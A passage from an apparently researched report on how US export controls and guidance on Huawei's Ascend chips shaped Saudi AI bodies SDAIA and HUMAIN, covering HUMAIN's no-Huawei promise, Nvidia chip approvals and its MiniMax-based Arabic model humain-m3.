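3. General Prohibition 10 forbids buying, using, storing or servicing an item with knowledge of such a violation.

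"Knowledge" here includes awareness that a violation is highly probable. *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025) explained that BIS put every possible buyer on notice by publishing its view. A company caught using the chips would have to show that BIS had authorised their production. BIS used the same method in 2022 against aircraft flown to Russia.

BIS officials had told industry groups that even a software update supporting an Ascend chip could count as servicing it. Lichtenbaum, a lawyer and former assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, called the legal basis for such a broad reading of the rule unclear.

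The Commerce Department first said that using Huawei's Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" could break US rules. China called the guidance "unilateral bullying", according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Urges BIS to Rescind Guidance Outlining Restrictions on Huawei Ascend Chips* (2025). The department then removed the phrase "anywhere in the world", and its revised press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), refers only to "the risks of using" Chinese chips. The law firm Akin Gump noted the update on 16 May in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025).

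This softened the announcement more than the policy. The guidance still addresses people and companies "in the United States and abroad", and the law firm Crowell & Moring read the controls as applying to non-Americans anywhere. Possible penalties include prison, fines and loss of export privileges. Losing access to American goods would probably have been the most damaging penalty for SDAIA, which had announced plans for more than 5,000 Nvidia chips in 2024.

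### The Ascend offer to SDAIA

Two months after the guidance, Huawei was trying to sell the 910B in Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Thailand, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Seeks AI Chip Clients in Middle East, Southeast Asia* (2025). The full Bloomberg article, which Advisor Perspectives reprinted, relies on about half a dozen anonymous sources. They said Huawei was offering low thousands of the older chip, as well as remote access to CloudMatrix 384, a system in China built with the more advanced 910C. Huawei had too few 910Cs to export.

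Saudi Arabia seemed open to buying, and one person described the talks with SDAIA as advanced. Huawei declined to comment, as did an SDAIA spokesperson, who said the matter was "outside our current scope". Potential customers in the UAE had shown no interest, and the state of the talks in Thailand was unclear. None of Huawei's approaches had produced a final deal.

There seems to be no later public report of a sale to SDAIA, a refusal or an American penalty. The talks may have lapsed, or SDAIA may have made a purchase without publicity.

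A few thousand chips would have been tiny compared with the Gulf's recent deals for well over a million from the American companies Nvidia and AMD, but not for SDAIA, whose planned Nvidia expansion was about the same size, though with better chips. Because CloudMatrix was in China, Saudi data rules would have made it awkward to use for government work. The BIS guidance names the 910C but does not mention remote use, so it is unclear whether renting the system would have been a violation.

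### The dispute in Washington

American officials disagreed about how to respond to Huawei's offer. At the time, the Commerce Department had not approved the chip exports needed for the deals that President Trump promoted in the Gulf in May 2025. According to Bloomberg's sources, officials who favoured the deals wanted quick approval because Huawei could otherwise sign up customers right away and send them larger volumes later.

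Others feared that large exports of American chips could end up benefiting China. They thought Nvidia's lead gave Washington leverage to demand stronger security conditions at foreign data centres. Huawei could offer only a few thousand chips, and not its best ones, so they saw no need for the United States to rush.

Huawei's production figures supported the second group's case in the short run. A senior administration official put its 2025 output at 200,000 AI chips, while demand in China exceeded a million. US officials and Huawei both judged its Ascend chips at least a generation behind Nvidia's. But the output figure left out 2.9 million 910B dies, the silicon at the heart of the chips, which Huawei had obtained from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Huawei may therefore have had more of the older chips to sell than its annual output suggested. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran BIS, told lawmakers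 in June 2025 that Washington "shouldn't take too much comfort" in the low production, because China had global ambitions.

Huawei's later statements fit Kessler's warning. Patrick (2026), in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*, reported that the company was considering this in June 2026. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) reported that in September, Guo Ping, the chair of Huawei's supervisory board, told new employees that the aim was for Ascend to run every AI model inside and outside China. Both reports describe ambitions rather than sales, and neither concerns SDAIA.

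In November 2025 the Trump administration approved advanced chips for both G42 and Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN. Middle East Eye reported that the decision upset some people in the US defence and security establishment, who remained wary of Chinese influence in the Gulf. One former senior official doubted that the UAE would be loyal to the United States and thought the Saudis "might be a little better".

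## What happened to the tie when HUMAIN sought American chips?

HUMAIN, the state-backed company that took over the ALLaM models from SDAIA in 2025, promised American officials that it would not buy Huawei equipment. Its chief executive made the promise public in October 2025, and three weeks later the United States approved a sale of advanced Nvidia chips to the company. As far as the public record shows, the promise covers only HUMAIN. Other parts of the Saudi state kept signing agreements with Huawei, although SDAIA seems not to have signed a new one. HUMAIN still used Chinese AI after making the promise. In September 2026 it released an Arabic model that it had commissioned from MiniMax, a Shanghai company.

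### How ALLaM moved from SDAIA to HUMAIN

The Public Investment Fund launched HUMAIN in May 2025 to build data centres, sell computing power and develop AI models and applications. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who chairs SDAIA's board, also chairs HUMAIN's, according to Wallstreetcn's *MiniMax M3“入籍”沙特，中国开源模型拿下“国家级大客户”*. HUMAIN's chief executive, Tareq Amin, previously ran the technology arm of Saudi Aramco, the state oil company.

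HUMAIN was formed through a merger that included the Saudi Company for AI and SDAIA's model-development team, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to launch a powerful new Arabic AI model suite*. It also brought in specialists from Aramco Digital and from Tonomus, Huawei's partner on AraMUS, so a few of its staff may have worked with Huawei. Arab News' *Tech company Humain to launch Allam, first Saudi-developed Arabic AI model* describes the staffing more loosely, as drawing on the expertise of Aramco Digital and the NCAI. The number of people who moved and the legal terms of the transfer do not seem to be public.

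The exact date of the handover is also unclear, but it most likely came with HUMAIN's launch in May 2025. SDAIA was still presenting ALLaM as its own model early that year, when it put the 7-billion-parameter version on Hugging Face after February's LEAP technology fair, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *SDAIA Lists ALLaM 7B Arabic Language Model on Hugging Face* reported. By August, HUMAIN had launched HUMAIN Chat, a chatbot that runs on a new 34-billion-parameter ALLaM.

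Accounts differ on how much of SDAIA's work went into the new model. Middle East AI News said the team had trained it from scratch, while HUMAIN said it "builds on" the NCAI's earlier releases. Both could be true if the team reused its data and methods but not the old weights. The project had grown. Amin later said that creating ALLaM took about 4,000 GPUs, roughly four times the highest number the NCAI reported having in 2024. Saudi Gazette reported more than eight petabytes of training data, about 900 times the raw text that the AraMUS team started with, so the figure probably includes unfiltered material or something other than text.

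SDAIA kept its role in policy, training and promoting AI within government. For example, it launched a National AI Index to measure how ready government bodies are to adopt the technology. It also seems to have still been seeking its own computing power after HUMAIN's launch, since two months later Bloomberg reported on SDAIA's talks about Huawei's Ascend chips.

The transfer mattered to Huawei even before anyone made a promise to Washington. The 2020 memorandum had covered Arabic-language AI and training, but the people who built Arabic models were no longer at SDAIA. Training was now the more obvious subject for cooperation, and Huawei had American competition there too. Arab News' *SDAIA signs seven major US technology partnerships* reports that SambaNova, an American AI company, agreed to support SDAIA with training camps, joint events and awareness campaigns. Those terms are very close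 to the ones in Huawei's 2024 memorandum.

### The promise and the US approval

HUMAIN planned to attract foreign technology companies by offering them computing power in Saudi Arabia. To do this, it needed advanced American chips, which required US export licences. In late October 2025, at an investment conference in Riyadh, Amin said he was confident of getting the licences because HUMAIN had given American officials detailed guarantees, including that it would not buy equipment from Huawei. "In our case, I will never do that," Amin said in Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025).

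This was three months after the reports about SDAIA and the Ascend chips. Amin may have wanted to reassure Washington that HUMAIN would not be the next customer, but HUMAIN does not appear to have published the guarantees or said when it gave them.

In the week of 18 November, Amin headed to the White House to help make the case for the chips, according to Bloomberg's *MBS’s Pivot to AI Hinges on Trump Deal to Import US Chips* (2025). On 19 November, the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed HUMAIN and Abu Dhabi's G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, then Nvidia's most advanced.

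The statement gives the conditions only briefly and does not mention Huawei. Both companies must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS, the export-control bureau, will monitor whether they do. The statement also said that BIS "is engaging with the companies" about the requirements, which suggests that some details were not yet settled.

In January 2026 the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "vague mandate" and urged the department to publish the requirements. It suggested that public standards should cover physical site security, cybersecurity and technology leaks to restricted countries. These proposals aren't evidence of what HUMAIN agreed to.

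The promise probably helped, judging by the order of events. Amin cited it as one reason for confidence, and G42 had made a similar break with Huawei before its own approval. But no public document shows that the United States demanded the promise or wrote it into a licence. The Commerce Department gave other reasons for the approvals, including American dominance in AI and the recent partnership agreements with both countries.

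### Chips delivered and chips still to come

The first Nvidia shipment arrived in December 2025. Amin said the team would have everything running before the new year, according to Arabian Business. By LEAP in September 2026, HUMAIN was offering a cloud service on Nvidia's B300 systems and said government bodies and companies were already using it. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* reported that systems with AMD's MI355X chips were also running. AMD's chips may count towards the November limit, because the Commerce Department expressed that limit in Nvidia-chip equivalents.

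HUMAIN's plans far exceed that limit. The month before the first delivery, it had announced that it would deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia units over three years, Saudi Gazette reported. It had also agreed to build a 500-megawatt data centre with Nvidia chips for Elon Musk's AI company xAI, according to Fortune (2025).

The Middle East Institute estimated that a one-gigawatt data centre holds roughly 500,000 chips. At that rate, the 35,000 chips in the first approval would use about 70 megawatts, and the xAI site alone would need around 250,000 chips. In October 2026 HUMAIN expanded its Nvidia deal by another 84 megawatts, 50 of them for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). By the same estimate, the expansion would need about 42,000 chips, more than the first approval covered. It is unclear whether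 HUMAIN has received further US licences for these chips.

HUMAIN therefore has a continuing reason to keep the Huawei promise. Buying from Huawei could put at risk many more chips than HUMAIN has received permission to buy. Washington would have had less leverage if it had approved everything at once.

### Who has to keep the promise?

Amin spoke only for HUMAIN, and the Commerce Department's conditions apply to the two companies it named. No public term covers SDAIA, the ministries or the many other companies that the Public Investment Fund owns. The unpublished conditions might go further, for instance by restricting the equipment or customers in HUMAIN's data centres, but they would most naturally apply to HUMAIN's own sites.

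Even for HUMAIN, the reported promise not to buy Huawei equipment is narrow. It doesn't clearly rule out renting servers from Huawei Cloud or keeping any Huawei equipment that the merged businesses already owned. G42 had gone further in one respect by saying it would phase out the Huawei hardware it had, though HUMAIN was a new company and may have had little to remove.

SDAIA could therefore buy Ascend chips without HUMAIN breaking its promise, at least as Bloomberg reported it. The purchase would still be risky. BIS guidance in May 2025 warned buyers everywhere about those chips, and because SDAIA and HUMAIN are both Saudi state bodies, American officials might hold SDAIA's purchase against HUMAIN when it next needed a licence. The crown prince chairs both boards, so SDAIA would have trouble presenting the decision as unrelated to HUMAIN.

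### Huawei's Saudi business continued

Other state companies did not treat the promise as national policy. On 15 December 2025, less than four weeks after the US approval, Riyadh Air announced a memorandum with Huawei on the airline's digital systems (Gad, 2025, *Riyad Air signs MoU with Huawei to advance digital capabilities*). Riyadh Air is the kingdom's new national carrier and, like HUMAIN, belongs to the Public Investment Fund.

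In June 2026 NHC Innovation, the technology arm of the National Housing Company, signed its agreement with Huawei in Shenzhen, alongside agreements with Lenovo and ByteDance. Arab News reported that the signing was part of an official visit by the housing minister, Majed Al-Hogail, so the government evidently knew of the agreement and approved. *Saudi Arabia signs construction, smart-city deals with Chinese firms* (Chang, 2026) reports that the visit also produced housing and construction agreements worth $507 million. The value of the Huawei agreement itself does not seem to be public. The housing company's chief executive said the partnership with China was expanding from construction into "smart-city technologies, city management and digital services".

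In May 2026, Huawei Cloud also made a company called GAPP its official distributor in Saudi Arabia. GAPP can offer Huawei's servers, AI tools and disaster recovery to local businesses and smaller distributors (Ismail, 2026, *Huawei, GAPP join forces to boost Saudi Arabia’s cloud ecosystem*). The signed commercial agreement shows that Huawei wants more Saudi cloud customers, but not that it has found them.

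The communications ministry only held talks with Huawei. In July 2026 the minister, Abdullah Alswaha, met Huawei's David Wang in Shenzhen to discuss expanding cooperation in AI and cloud computing, according to the ministry's announcement, *Communications Minister Meets with Chinese Tech Giants* (MCIT, 2026). Alswaha also met 20 gifted Saudi students who had completed an AI course that Huawei ran with Mawhiba, a Saudi foundation for talented young people. That figure is a rare official count of people Huawei has trained in AI, but SDAIA had no announced role in the course.

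On the same trip, Alswaha discussed chips for running finished AI models with another Chinese company, Intellifusion. Eight months after the US approval, a Saudi minister was openly exploring Chinese alternatives to American AI chips. But the ministry also signed a partnership with HUMAIN on 1 September to develop AI infrastructure (MCIT 2026), so it was not choosing China over HUMAIN.

Huawei used LEAP that month to promote its own AI hardware, including the Atlas SuperPoD, which links up to 8,192 of its AI processors. Telecoms Chamber's *Huawei Reaffirms Saudi Arabia Commitment With Full-Stack AI Push at LEAP 2026* describes the products on offer. There seems to be no public record of a Saudi buyer. A purchase would matter much more than the airline or housing agreements, because it would put Huawei's chips at the centre of a Saudi AI project.

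None of this involves SDAIA, whose last publicly known agreement with Huawei is still the memorandum of September 2024. The two may be carrying out that memorandum quietly, or either side may have let it lapse. The 2025 promise to Washington can't fully explain the lack of a newer public agreement, since it did not deter the airline or the housing company. The loss of the ALLaM team and the number of American partners available may have mattered as much.

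### An Arabic model from China

On 3 September 2026 HUMAIN announced humain-m3, an Arabic model it had commissioned and received from the Chinese company MiniMax. The model extends MiniMax-M3, which MiniMax had released in June for others to download and modify.

Humain-m3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 428 billion parameters. Part of it consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token of text. According to MiniMax, only about 23 billion of the base model's parameters are active at a time. The computer has to store all 428 billion, but does roughly as much arithmetic per token as it would for a model with 23 billion. Humain-m3 is about six times the size of the largest ALLaM model from 2024, but should need about a third of the computation per token.

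To improve the base model's Arabic, the developers trained it further on more than a trillion tokens of text originally written in Arabic, according to HUMAIN's announcement in GDN Online. SDAIA had built most of its first ALLaM models the same way, starting from Meta's Llama 2, but with far less original Arabic text. The starting model is now Chinese instead of American, and a foreign company did the work that SDAIA's own team had done in 2024.

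HUMAIN tested the model on seven public sets of Arabic questions and reported these averages, which Wallstreetcn listed:

| Model | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| humain-m3 | 89.37% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 87.34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 87.30% |
| MiniMax-M3, before the Arabic training | 80.34% |

The nine-point gain over the base model is better evidence that the Arabic training worked than the two-point lead over the American models, both of which now have successors. AraMUS and ALLaM came before humain-m3, although Dou's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3* called it the first large language model designed specifically for Arabic.

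HUMAIN first offered the model as a preview for researchers and developers. It planned to release the weights in October, after safety training, under MiniMax's licence. Anyone with the weights could then run the model on their own machines, under the Chinese company's terms.

### Why the promise did not exclude MiniMax

The promise covered equipment from Huawei. MiniMax is a different company, and a language model is a file of learned numbers that HUMAIN can run on Nvidia or AMD chips. The main US chip controls limit what Chinese companies can receive, and a Saudi company that receives a Chinese model doesn't send China any chips.

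HUMAIN's announcement does not give the location of the training or the chips used. If MiniMax trained the model on HUMAIN's Nvidia chips in Riyadh, a Chinese company would have had access to hardware that the United States doesn't want Chinese companies to buy. There is no public evidence that this happened, and MiniMax could have trained the model elsewhere. The unpublished security requirements may cover such access.

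Amin's case for open models, whose weights others can download, was mostly practical. Amin told Martin (2026), in *The ‘Switzerland’ of AI*, that building a leading model takes experienced scientists and enormous computing power. OpenAI has hundreds of thousands of GPUs, far more than HUMAIN had for ALLaM. Amin thought that the region would eventually catch up, and that open models were nearly as good as the best in the meantime.

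Open weights also protect HUMAIN against losing access. Earlier that summer, an American export-control order had interrupted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model days after its release, and worldwide service resumed only in July, according to Wallstreetcn. A customer that holds a model's weights can keep running it if online access is cut off, although it may still depend on the developer for improvements. Amin said that open weights gave HUMAIN an answer "regardless of whatever geopolitical scenario comes our way".

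Amin wanted HUMAIN to be "a Switzerland for open models", with suppliers from several countries. HUMAIN was also working with Reflection AI, an American company, to improve ALLaM, and in August it had announced a collaboration with France's Mistral (2026). Amin's reasons applied to open models in general, and he did not explain in the interview why HUMAIN had picked MiniMax over an American or French developer for its new Arabic model.

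No US official seems to have publicly objected to humain-m3. Three months before its launch, The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) argued that an American strategy built around chips might struggle against cheap and capable Chinese models that anyone can download. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) took the launch as a sign that the kingdom was deepening its AI ties with China while pursuing American partnerships. The MiniMax deal did not visibly hurt HUMAIN's American business in the short run, since the expanded Nvidia agreement came seven weeks later, with most of the new capacity intended for an American customer.
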